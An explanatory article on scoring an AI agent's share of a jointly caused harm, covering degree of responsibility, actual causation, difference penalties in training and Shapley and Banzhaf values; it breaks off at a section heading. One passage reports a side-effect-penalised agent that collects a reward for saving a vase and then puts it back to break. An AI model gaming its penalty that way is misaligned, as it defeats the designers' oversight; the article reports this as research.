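# Degree of responsibility, blameworthiness and the Shapley value as measures of an AI agent's share of a harm

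## What is being measured when an agent's share of a harm is scored?

A measure of responsibility is a rule that gives each of several actors a number for its part in a harm they caused together. Lawyers have long needed such rules, because several firms may poison the same river, or a surgeon may worsen an injury that a careless driver caused. Engineers now need them for AI agents, programs that act on their own, because these often cause harm together with people or other programs. The two best-known measures are the degree of responsibility and the Shapley value. The degree of responsibility, which the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004, scores an actor by how close its act came to being decisive. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average harm an actor adds across all the orders in which the actors could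 have joined in.

Both measures are calculated from how much harm occurred and how much would have occurred if some of the actors had behaved differently. People want the resulting numbers either to divide the blame for a past harm or to train an agent to do less harm.

### One harm, two contributors

Suppose an AI agent and a person share a server disk that also holds a company's order database. One afternoon, when the disk has only 60 GB free, the agent writes 50 GB of log files while the person copies 50 GB of video onto it. The disk fills up, the database crashes, and the staff spend 12 hours re-entering lost orders.

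The harm function H(a) gives the size of the harm when the actors take the joint action a, which lists what each actor does. In this list, 1 means that an actor fills its 50 GB and 0 means that it writes nothing, and the agent comes first. H(1,1) = 12. The function also covers joint actions that never took place. H(1,0), H(0,1) and H(0,0) are all 0, because at most 50 GB is written, which fits into 60 GB. The zeros in the brackets stand for the default action, the action an actor is imagined to take instead of its real one, which is usually to refrain.

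The harm game v gives each group S of actors a value v(S), which is the harm H if the actors in S act as they did and all others take their default action, minus H if everyone takes the default action. The subtraction removes harm that none of the actors caused. If a faulty cable had cost the staff 2 hours anyway, H(1,1) would be 14 and H(0,0) would be 2, and v for the pair would still be 12. In cooperative game theory, a "game" is any function that assigns a value to every group of players. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, construct "liability games" for accident law in much the same way, with the value of a group equal to the damage its members would have caused without the others.

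Small changes to the story change the game a lot. The table gives v, in hours of lost work, for every subset of the two actors.

| Free space and default action | Nobody | Agent only | Person only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 GB free; default is to write nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 GB free; default is to write nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 60 GB free; agent's default is a 15 GB compressed log | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

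With 60 GB free it takes both actors to crash the database, and with 40 GB free either one is enough. The top and bottom rows describe the same events and differ only in what the agent supposedly would have done otherwise. That difference makes the person's copying sufficient for the crash, because 50 GB and 15 GB together exceed the 60 GB available.

So the default action is a substantive choice, and researchers make it differently. Richens, Beard and Thompson (*Counterfactual harm*, 2022) point out that the natural comparison is a placebo for a medicine, but standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision. Doing nothing can be a terrible default, as when an agent is driving a car on a highway and inaction would probably cause a crash (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021). Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic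 (*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, 2021) replace an actor's behaviour with the best it could have done given how the others behaved, which is a more demanding standard than refraining from acting. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility, a fixed level of well-being, instead of a default action.

### Where the "what if" numbers come from

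Nobody observed H(0,1). Its value follows from an understanding of how disks and databases work, and a structural causal model is a way of writing that understanding down: a set of variables linked by equations that say how each is determined by the others. Let A and P be 1 if the agent and the person write their files and 0 if they do not, and let F be the free space in gigabytes. Three equations are enough:

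- W = 50A + 50P (gigabytes written)
- C = 1 if W > F, and 0 otherwise (the crash)
- H = 12C (hours lost)

F and the reasons the agent and the person decided to write come from outside the model. To find out what would have happened without the agent's files, we set A = 0, leave everything else unchanged and solve again. With F = 60, this gives W = 50, C = 0 and H = 0. The equations run in one direction only. If someone crashes the database by hand, C becomes 1 but W doesn't change, because the equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) makes this comparison and gives the example of a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. The fire variable is the minimum of the other two if the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, and the maximum if either is enough. The disk has the same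 structure, with the minimum at 60 GB and the maximum at 40 GB.

A log of the afternoon would not show which of these equations holds, because in both cases it would record that the agent wrote, the person wrote and the database crashed. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a paper on training agents that use software tools, makes this point about failed runs that contain two errors. The same run fits a model in which either error alone causes failure and a model in which failure requires both. Correcting one error rescues the run only in the second model.

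More data of the same kind may not help. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while a second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either drug 80% of patients survive, so comparing survival rates does not distinguish the drugs. But 10% of the patients who take the second drug are killed by it and would have lived untreated, while the first drug kills no one. Finding this difference requires the model, because no patient can be observed both treated and untreated.

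Halpern accepts that two reasonable people may use different models and reach different verdicts, and that his formalism has no procedure for choosing between the models. He regards this as a merit because it moves the argument to which model better describes the world, which is what lawyers usually end up arguing about. The drawback is that every score depends on a model somebody has chosen.

### The but-for test and where it fails

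The oldest test to apply to such a model is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use it widely in injury cases. In the 60 GB disk example, removing either the agent's files or the person's files would have prevented the crash, so the test counts both acts as causes, but it does not give each one a share.

On the 40 GB disk, setting A = 0 leaves W = 50, which is still more than 40, so the database crashes. Setting P = 0 has the same result. Neither act passes the but-for test, so the test identifies no cause for the 12-hour loss, even though the loss disappears if both actors refrain. The harm is overdetermined, meaning it would have happened even if any one of its contributors had refrained. Ferey and Dehez argue in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016) that a strict but-for rule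 leads to paradoxes and offends common sense in such cases.

In Anderson v. Minneapolis (1920), sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire alone would have done all the damage, yet the court treated the railway as a cause. Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* describes how the American Law Institute, whose "Restatements" summarise the common law, adopted that approach and later debated abandoning it where the other cause was innocent. Supporters of the change thought it unfair to hold someone liable for a loss that would have happened without any wrongdoing. The same doubt arises when an AI agent contributes to a harm that a hardware fault would have caused anyway.

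There are two common ways to handle this problem. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, apply the but-for condition to groups as well as individuals. In the 40 GB disk example, neither actor meets the condition alone but the pair does, and a further step divides the pair's responsibility between its members. Halpern instead tests a single actor while letting the rest of the situation vary. The fire depends on the lightning if we also suppose that nobody dropped a match, and the degree of responsibility is based on how many such suppositions are needed.

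### Turning the test into a number

The difference penalty extends the but-for test by measuring how much the agent's action changed the harm, not just whether it did. It equals the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if the agent had taken its default action and everyone else had acted as they did. In the harm game, this is v(everyone) − v(everyone except the agent), the agent's marginal contribution. An actor's marginal contribution is the change in harm when it joins a given group of acting actors, and here that group is all the others.

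On the 60 GB disk, the agent and the person each have a penalty of 12 − 0 = 12 hours, which adds up to 24 hours for a loss of 12. On the 40 GB disk, each penalty is 12 − 12 = 0, so the total is 0. If the agent's default is the compressed log, its penalty on the 60 GB disk also falls to 0.

The penalty can be negative when an agent leaves things better than its default action would have. With deaths as the harm, both drugs above have an average penalty of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, because the lives saved outnumber the lives lost. Richens and colleagues count only the cases in which the patient ends up worse off than under the default action, so they get 0 for the harmless drug and 0.1 for the lethal one.

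The idea was used in multi-agent learning before it was applied to harms. Where several agents share one team reward, it has been known since 1999 as the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had not acted. Choosing the default action is a problem there too. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a variant that avoids the choice by averaging over the actions the agent would normally take, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) selects a default from the agent's past experience.

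### How a score trains an agent

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a reward for each and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. To discourage harm, the designer subtracts a penalty, and the agent then learns to maximise

task reward − λ × score,

where the weight λ sets how much task reward the designer will give up to lower the score by one unit. Richens and colleagues use this form, with their measure of harm as the score. Lindner and colleagues review a related family, called impact regularisers, in which the score is the distance between the present state of the world and the state a default policy would have produced. Distance is cruder than harm, since improvements may count against the agent too.

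Suppose keeping its log files earns the agent a task reward of 5, and the score is the difference penalty, weighted by λ. On the 60 GB disk, with the person copying video as before, writing the logs earns 5 − 12λ and refraining earns 0, so the agent learns to refrain once λ exceeds 5/12, or about 0.42. On the 40 GB disk, writing them earns 5 whatever λ is, so raising λ won't make the agent refrain.

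This kind of counterfactual feedback works, at least in simulation. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained teams of eight simulated firefighting agents in a simulator that could restore any moment of a fire exactly. After each step, the simulator reran that step without one agent's water or firebreak, using the same random draws, and the extra burning in the rerun was that agent's credit. Over eight training runs, the average burn score was 20.9%, compared with 26.6% under a shared team reward. An agent that treated the same cells in the same way as a teammate earned zero, as in the 40 GB case but with a benefit instead of a harm. A neural network that estimated each agent's credit without replay did no better than the shared reward, and its estimates were 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replaying to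 the end of the fire. A difference penalty is therefore only as good as the model that supplies its second term, and few real settings can be rewound. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the approach to language models that solve problems together, rewarding each model according to how the joint result changes without it.

### Blame after the fact and penalties in training

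A judge divides the loss in a single case after the harm has happened. In Webb v Barclays Bank, an English appeal of 2001 that Ferey and Dehez analyse, a bank employee fell on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital later negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the further loss from the amputation at £112,008. It charged the bank with all of the loss from the fall and a quarter of the loss from the amputation, and the hospital with the remaining three quarters. The shares, £81,947 and £84,006, must add up to the total loss because a victim may recover the damage only once. The division must also treat like contributors alike and fit what happened, including, as here, who was more at fault.

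Unlike a verdict, a training penalty is applied to the learner thousands of times and matters only through the behaviour it makes more or less rewarding. Adding 100 to the score of every available action would make the scores meaningless as verdicts. But in a single choice like the one about the log files, it wouldn't change what the agent learns, because the differences between the actions' scores would stay the same.

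A rule that gives good incentives may therefore divide a loss badly. Ferey and Dehez note that in a two-step accident, where the first wrongdoer causes a damage d₁ and the second aggravates it by d₂, the cheapest outcome for society may require the first to pay d₁ + d₂ and the second to pay d₂. These amounts are the two difference penalties, and in the Webb case they would be £165,953 and £112,008, a total of £277,961 for a loss of £165,953. Ferey and Dehez consider such a result arguably unfair even if the surplus did not go to the victim, and they see a trade-off between fairness and incentives. The objection matters much less for an AI agent in training, because nobody collects the penalty. Triantafyllou and colleagues also separate the two purposes, saying that they aim to evaluate agents' contributions rather than to help agents learn.

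Training requires that an agent which lowers its score also causes less harm, and that it has no easier way to lower the score. The second requirement is hard to meet. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent's penalty grows as the world moves further from how it would be if the agent had done nothing, in which case the vase would be broken. So the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt.

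## How is a degree of responsibility computed?

Computing a degree of responsibility takes two steps. We first settle whether an act was a cause of the harm, and then count how many other things would have to change before the harm depended on that act. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) takes its test for causes from a definition that Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. The definition covers actual causes, which are the acts that caused a particular outcome. For example, it applies to whether 30 years of smoking gave one man cancer last year, but not to whether smoking causes cancer in general.

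### The definition of an actual cause

The test needs a structural causal model and a context, meaning the values of whatever lies outside the model, such as the free space on the disk. Suppose that in this context a variable X had the value x and the outcome occurred. Then X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if it meets these conditions:

- AC1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2. We can divide the variables inside the model into a path group, which contains X, and a side group, and find another value x′ for X and a setting of the side group such that:
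  - (a) if X takes the value x′ and the side group takes that setting, the outcome does not occur;
  - (b) if X keeps the value x and the side group takes that setting, the outcome does occur, and it still occurs if we put any of the path variables back to their actual values.
- AC3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 matters when the candidate cause consists of several facts. For example, it keeps "he dropped a match and sneezed" from counting as a cause of a forest fire.

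Part (a) of AC2 is the but-for test, except that we may first move the side group to an imagined setting, which Halpern and Pearl call a contingency. Either 50 GB write was enough to crash the database on the 40 GB disk, so the crash does not depend on the agent's files in the actual setting. If we put the person's variable P in the side group and set it to 0, the crash does depend on the agent, because with A = 0 nobody writes anything, so (a) holds. For (b), we set A back to 1 and leave P at 0. The agent's 50 GB alone exceed 40 GB, so the database crashes, and it still crashes if we reset the gigabytes written to their actual value of 100. The agent's writing is therefore an actual cause, and by symmetry so is the person's.

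Part (a) is too easy to satisfy on its own, because a clever choice of contingency can make an outcome depend on almost anything. Part (b) therefore requires the act to be enough to bring about the outcome in that contingency by the route it actually took. Halpern describes the setting of the side group as removing side effects that might mask what the act does.

### From a cause to a score

Let k be the smallest number of side variables that must be changed from their actual values to satisfy AC2. An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 0 if the act is not a cause. On the 40 GB disk we had to change one variable, so the agent and the person each score 1/2. On the 60 GB disk, where the crash required both of them, no change is necessary and each scores 1.

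Chockler and Halpern explain the idea with an election in which eleven people vote and Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had chosen Mr. G instead, however, the count would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter of Mr. B would have been decisive. Because five changes are needed, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and scores 1. An 8–3 win needs two changes, so each winning voter scores 1/3, and in a 1001–0 win each scores 1/501. Those who voted for Mr. G score 0 whatever the count, because switching to Mr. B could never have made Mr. B lose.

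The scores of all the voters add up to 11/6 after the landslide and 6 after the narrow win, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Each score describes how far one actor is from being decisive, so it can also measure how robust a system is. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a program that must reach a certain condition at some point. If the condition holds in only one of the program's states, that state has a score of 1. If it holds in three, each has a score of 1/3, and the condition could fail in any two of them without the program failing the requirement.

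### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Preemption is a harder case than a landslide. In a long-standing philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was also perfect, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, suggest reading Suzy as a car's autopilot, Billy as the human driver overseeing it, and the bottle as a pedestrian the car injures.

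The simplest model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for the bottle, BS, which is 1 if either of them throws. This is the 40 GB disk again, and both children score 1/2. That can't be right for Billy, whose rock never touched the bottle. The trouble lies in the model, which would look the same if the two rocks had struck together. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a variable for each hit:

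- SH = 1 if ST = 1 (Suzy's rock hits if she throws)
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0 (Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers has not hit)
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1

In the actual context ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0.

To test whether Billy is a cause, we try the contingency in which Suzy does not throw. Part (a) holds, because without either throw the bottle survives. Part (b) fails because BH lies on the path from Billy's throw to the bottle, so we may reset it to its actual value of 0. If Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock does not hit, the bottle stays whole. Moving BH to the side group does not help, because once we fix BH, Billy's throw can no longer affect the bottle. No contingency works, so Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

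Suzy is a cause in this model, but her score depends on which contingencies we accept. If we suppose that Billy does not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw. This contingency requires one change, so k = 1 and Suzy scores 1/2. But we can instead put BT and BH in the side group and hold both at their actual values, 1 and 0. If Suzy then does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. Nothing in the side group has changed, so k = 0 and Suzy scores 1.

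This contingency is odd because Billy throws with nothing in the way and still misses, although the story says his aim is perfect. Chockler and Halpern consider a stricter version of the definition that accepts only "allowable" settings. If this miss is not allowable, we must again suppose that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

A score of 1 is reasonable because only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, but so is 1/2, because the second rock would have broken it even if she hadn't thrown. In the car example, the autopilot could similarly score less because the driver was about to make the same mistake. The definition leaves that choice to whoever decides what is allowable.

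### How the modified definition changes the score

Halpern and Pearl revised AC2(b) in 2005, after Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a case in which the original gave a doubtful answer. The revision also required that the outcome still occur if only some of the side variables moved to their new settings. Other philosophers produced further counterexamples. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) instead allows side variables to be held only at their actual values. This reflects how people argue that Suzy broke the bottle, by pointing out that her rock hit and Billy's did not. We can suppose that Billy's rock misses, because it did, but we can't suppose that he never threw. Part (b) becomes unnecessary, because setting the act and the side variables to their actual values just reproduces what happened.

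Under this rule neither write to the 40 GB disk is a cause by itself, since we can no longer suppose that the other did not happen. The two together are a cause, because the database would have stayed up if neither had happened, and each write is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) adapt the score to this rule in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. They set it at 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number we hold fixed, for whichever cause makes this total smallest. Each write belongs to a cause of size two and scores 1/2. In the 11–0 election any six votes together form a cause, so each voter scores 1/6.

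| Case | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 60 GB disk, agent or person | 1 | 1 |
| 40 GB disk, agent or person | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 election, any voter | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 election, a winning voter | 1 | 1 |
| Throws only in the model, Suzy or Billy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Throws and hits in the model, Suzy | 1, or 1/2 with allowable settings only | 1/2 |
| Throws and hits in the model, Billy | 0 | 0 |

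Only Suzy's score differs. The original version does not count holding BH at 0, because BH's value does not change. The modified version does count it, so Suzy's throw and the held variable make k = 2. Two results that Halpern proves partly explain why the scores agree elsewhere. An act that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three definitions, and anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two older ones.

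Alechina and colleagues applied the score to plans that fail because team members do not do their tasks. If a plan needs two tasks, each assigned to a different member, and one member skips hers, she scores 1. If both skip, each scores 1/2. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission scores 1/n. The arithmetic is the same as for the landslide, but the result is less comfortable here, because a worker's responsibility shrinks as more colleagues neglect their work.

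### An agent that acts many times

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before a harm occurs, many of them in response to what others did. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the score to this setting. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard model of teamwork. At every step, each agent sees part of the situation and chooses an action, and the joint action moves the world, with some randomness, into its next state. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probabilities of its actions based on its information state, which is what it knows or remembers at that moment.

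In this setting, causes and contingencies consist only of actions. An agent's score is the largest value of m/k over all the actual causes in which it takes part, where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and its contingency together. An agent that took two of three actions that together caused a loss would score 2/3.

The modified definition gives odd results here. In one example, a bodyguard suspects that somebody will try to poison his client at dinner, and he can put an antidote into the water or the wine. He chooses the water. An assassin who has watched him poisons the wine, and the client dies. The assassin's action is a cause by the but-for test, since poison in the water would have done no harm, and the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1. The bodyguard's action also qualifies as a cause, because the client lives if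 we hold the assassin's action at "wine" and move the antidote to the wine. With one action in the cause and one in the contingency, m/k is 1/2 for the bodyguard, even though he had no control over the result, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had proposed discarding contingencies that are less normal than what really happened. This does not work here. Because the assassin sees where the antidote goes, it is abnormal for the poison and antidote to be in the same drink, and when we discard that contingency, the assassin's action also stops being a cause.

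Triantafyllou and colleagues draw two requirements from examples of this kind. Counterfactual Eligibility requires that an action be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the imagined course of events as in the real one. They base it on the example of an assassin who, if stopped from poisoning once, would poison at the next opportunity. Actual Cause-Witness Minimality requires that no smaller collection of actions, counting cause and contingency together, would be enough. The bodyguard's case violates this requirement because the assassin's action is enough without the bodyguard's.

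Their own definition starts from the but-for test for groups. It takes a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have averted the outcome, with every agent otherwise following its policy. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent's information state when it acted would have been the same under these changes, and part of the contingency if not. At the dinner, the assassin's action is such a set by itself, so he scores 1 and the bodyguard 0.

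The researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to measure how often the older definitions break these requirements. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N, and in every round the team whose two cards have the higher total wins a prize worth 1 to N points. Two agents with simple fixed policies played against two opponents who chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers kept 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched through the agents' alternative plays, considering sets of at most four actions.

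In one game with N = 5, all four players matched their cards to the prize in every round and drew 0–0. Even this simple game had 19 combinations of cause, alternative play and contingency. One agent could have won for its team by playing a 1 or a 2 instead of its 5 in the first round, presumably because the opponents bid lower once they lead. That agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. No single change by its partner would have been enough to win, and the partner's degree is 1/2.

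With N = 6 the agents take 12 actions between them. In most of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly placed at least 2 of the 12 in a cause when they belonged in a contingency, and the but-for definition did so with at least 3. Under the modified definition, at least 4 causes also failed the minimality requirement, in games that mostly had 13 or more causes. In the worst game for each scoring method, correcting these errors changed the two agents' scores by a combined total of 50% to 112%, depending on whether the score was m/k or one of the weighted averages over many causes that the researchers also tried. A typical game may show much less change. The m/k score was the most sensitive to breaches of Counterfactual Eligibility. Enforcing minimality changed it in only 1 of the 250 games, so the bodyguard's problem rarely affected this score in Goofspiel. This is probably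 because m/k uses each agent's highest ratio and the non-minimal causes tend to be large.

### When the environment is random

All these scores depend on what would have happened otherwise. In a random environment, the probabilities alone do not determine this, as the example of the two drugs with equal survival rates showed.

To get a definite answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a Gumbel-Max model, which is a type of structural causal model. For each possible next state, the model adds a random number to the logarithm of the state's probability. The random numbers come from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest sum occurs. To work out a "what if", we keep the random numbers and change the probabilities. Gumbel-Max models have a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the result can change to another state only if that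 state's probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed state's.

This can decide a case. In the example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients, and a drug cures 80% of those who take it and kills the other 20%. For a patient who took the drug and died, not taking it would have raised the probability of death from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, and lowered the probability of survival from 0.8 to 0.5, a factor of 0.625. Because survival would have become less likely relative to death, a Gumbel-Max model implies that he would have died anyway. The drug gets a score of 0 for every such death, although in the example half of these patients would have lived without it. An AI agent whose actions are usually helpful but sometimes fatal could escape responsibility in the same way.

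The Goofspiel calculations also assume that the agents' policies and all the random events of the game are known. Researchers can arrange that in a simulator, but for a deployed agent they would have to infer both from logs.

### How hard the calculation is

A contingency is a combination of values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Forty yes-or-no variables in the side group have about a trillion possible settings. Under the original definition, deciding whether an act is a cause is NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has two possible values. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves them all quickly. In general models, where variables can take more values, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, a class that theorists believe is harder still. This class contains questions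 of the form "is there a choice of these values such that, for every choice of those, the condition holds?" AC2 has this form because one contingency must pass the test in (b) for every subset of the path variables.

Computing the score is only a little harder than answering the yes-or-no question. Suppose a device could instantly decide whether an act's score is at least a given value. A model with n variables has only about n possible scores, so we could find the right one by repeated halving. This takes about ten questions for a thousand variables, so the difficulty is in answering each one. Chockler and Halpern prove that no essentially easier method exists for general models, and report the same result for binary models with a device that answers NP questions.

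Alechina and colleagues show that computing the score is still Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general under the modified definition. Real problems often have a simpler structure, so they also study monotone models, whose equations combine yes-or-no variables using only "and" and "or". In these models, causes can be found quickly, but computing the score is still NP-complete. If the equations use only "and", both can be done quickly. Their team plans always produce monotone models, and they produce "and"-only models when each step has just one way to get what it needs. Written with yes-or-no variables, the 60 GB disk example uses "and" and the 40 GB disk example uses "or". The model of the two rocks is not monotone, because Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not.

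For games and other long interactions, Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a search to approximate the degree of responsibility. Their method picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either adds another change or stops and tests whether the changes so far would have reversed the outcome. It returns more often to branches that have raised an agent's score or come close to reversing the outcome. It drops any branch that only adds changes to a set already known to reverse the outcome, since the larger set can't be minimal. They tested the method on three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with 50 games for each configuration and ten runs per game.

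When the random events of the game were known, the search found the target scores in every run of almost every configuration. The exception was Goofspiel with 13 cards, where it found them in 96% of runs. For the largest games, the target was only a lower bound on the true scores. In Euchre with 10 cards, the search needed at most 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion. In Spades with 10 cards, it needed at most 350,000, while an exhaustive search could take up to 6.2 billion.

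The results were weaker when the random events had to be inferred from the record of the game. In that case the method draws ten possible sets of events that fit the record, computes the scores for each and averages them. In more than 75% of runs the largest error in any agent's score was at most 0.25, which is half the difference between the score of a sole decisive actor and that of one of two actors who were each sufficient. The method did best in Goofspiel with 9 cards, where the error was at most 0.15 in 86% of runs. More computing would not have removed the errors, because many scores were still wrong after a search long enough to solve most of the sampled games exactly.

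## How do the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and other semivalues divide a harm?

The degree of responsibility depends on the easiest way to make an actor decisive, and the scores of several actors need not add up to a fixed total. The Shapley value instead accounts for every group the actor could have joined, and its shares always add up to the whole harm.

Suppose the disk has 60 GB free, the agent (A) writes 50 GB of logs, and two people, B and C, each copy 20 GB of video to it. The crash happens only if A and at least one of the people write, because A alone writes 50 GB and B and C together write only 40 GB. All three write, and the staff lose 12 hours. In the harm game, v is 12 for the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other group.

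### Averaging over joining orders

If the actors join one at a time, each taking its default action until it joins, then in every order one actor's arrival triggers the crash and adds all 12 hours.

| Joining order | Actor whose arrival adds the 12 hours |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

The agent triggers the crash in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3 of the harm, or 8 hours. B and C each get 1/6, or 2 hours. The calculation uses orders only to treat the actors alike, and the result would be the same if all three had written at the same moment.

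With more actors, listing the orders is wasteful, because what an actor adds depends on who came before it and not on their sequence. Take an actor i and a group S of the others. The members of S can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the n − |S| − 1 actors who come after i can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Out of n! orders in all, S is therefore exactly the group ahead of i in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of them. This gives the usual formula:

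share of i = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. With three actors, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single other actor and 1/3 for the pair. The agent adds nothing to the empty group and 12 hours to each of the other three groups, which again makes 12 × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 8.

In the earlier case where two actors each write 50 GB, each actor's Shapley value is 6 hours, whether the disk is 60 GB or 40 GB.

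### The axioms behind the average

Shapley justified his value by a list of requirements, or axioms, which no other rule meets. The usual list, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, also uses, has four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to exactly the total harm.
- Symmetry: two actors who would add the same harm to every group get the same share.
- Null player: an actor who adds nothing to any group gets 0.
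- Additivity: if the same acts cause two harms, an actor's share of the combined harm is the sum of its shares of each.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list of axioms, which has only three because his version of efficiency also covers null players.

Suppose a harm occurs exactly when every member of some group acts. The members are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so the first three axioms force an equal split within the group. Every other game is a sum of such games, some with a minus sign, so additivity leaves only one rule. The disk crash is the game that needs A and B, plus the game that needs A and C, minus the game that needs all three. Each is worth 12 hours, and subtracting the third avoids counting the crash twice when all three write. So the agent's share is 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 hours, and B's is 6 + 0 − 4 = 2.

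Additivity is the least obvious axiom because it ties the division of one harm to the division of others. Neyman showed that the axioms still single out the Shapley value when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the one at hand, where a subgame is the same game with some of the actors left out. All-or-nothing harms raise another difficulty because the sum of two all-or-nothing games is usually not all-or-nothing. Shapley asked whether axioms could single out a value on such games alone, and *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* proves that they can.

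The economist H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, requires that if a game changes so that an actor's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same, the actor's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule with this property. The requirement implies that an actor's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. The null player axiom also follows, by an argument in a working paper by Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. In a game with no harm, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in that game, all 0, so its share is also 0.

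The 1982 proof covers superadditive games, in which two separate groups acting together cause at least as much harm as the sum of what each would cause alone. Overdetermined harms break this condition. On the 40 GB disk, each actor alone would have caused a loss of 12 hours, and together they caused a loss of 12, not 24. In their 2021 paper on blame attribution, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove the result without this condition for teams that fall short of their best possible performance. Young's property is about marginal contributions and does not guarantee that an actor's blame falls when its behaviour improves.

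### Counting every group equally

The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. It gives each of the 2^(n−1) groups of other actors the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), as if each actor's membership were decided by a separate fair coin flip. The agent adds 12 hours to three of the four possible groups, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4 of the harm, or 9 hours. B adds 12 hours only to the group that consists of the agent alone, so B gets 1/4, or 3 hours, and so does C. The three shares add up to 15 hours, but the loss was 12.

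The Banzhaf shares can also add up to far less than the whole harm. If a harm needs all ten of its contributors, each one is decisive only when the other nine are in the group. Each gets 1/512 of the harm, and together they get less than 2%, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them a tenth. With only two actors, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the total blame that different methods assign in a simulation. Four agents moved through a graph, each choosing an upper or a lower level at every step. The team gained a point if at least m agents chose the lower level and lost one otherwise. All four always chose the upper level, so the team failed at every step. For each m from 1 to 4, the Shapley value distributed the whole loss. The Banzhaf formula gives totals of 1/2, 3/2, 3/2 and 1/2 times the loss for m = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scoring each agent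 by how much it could have improved the outcome alone, with the others unchanged, gives a total of four times the loss when m is 1 and zero when m is 2 or more.

### The whole family of semivalues

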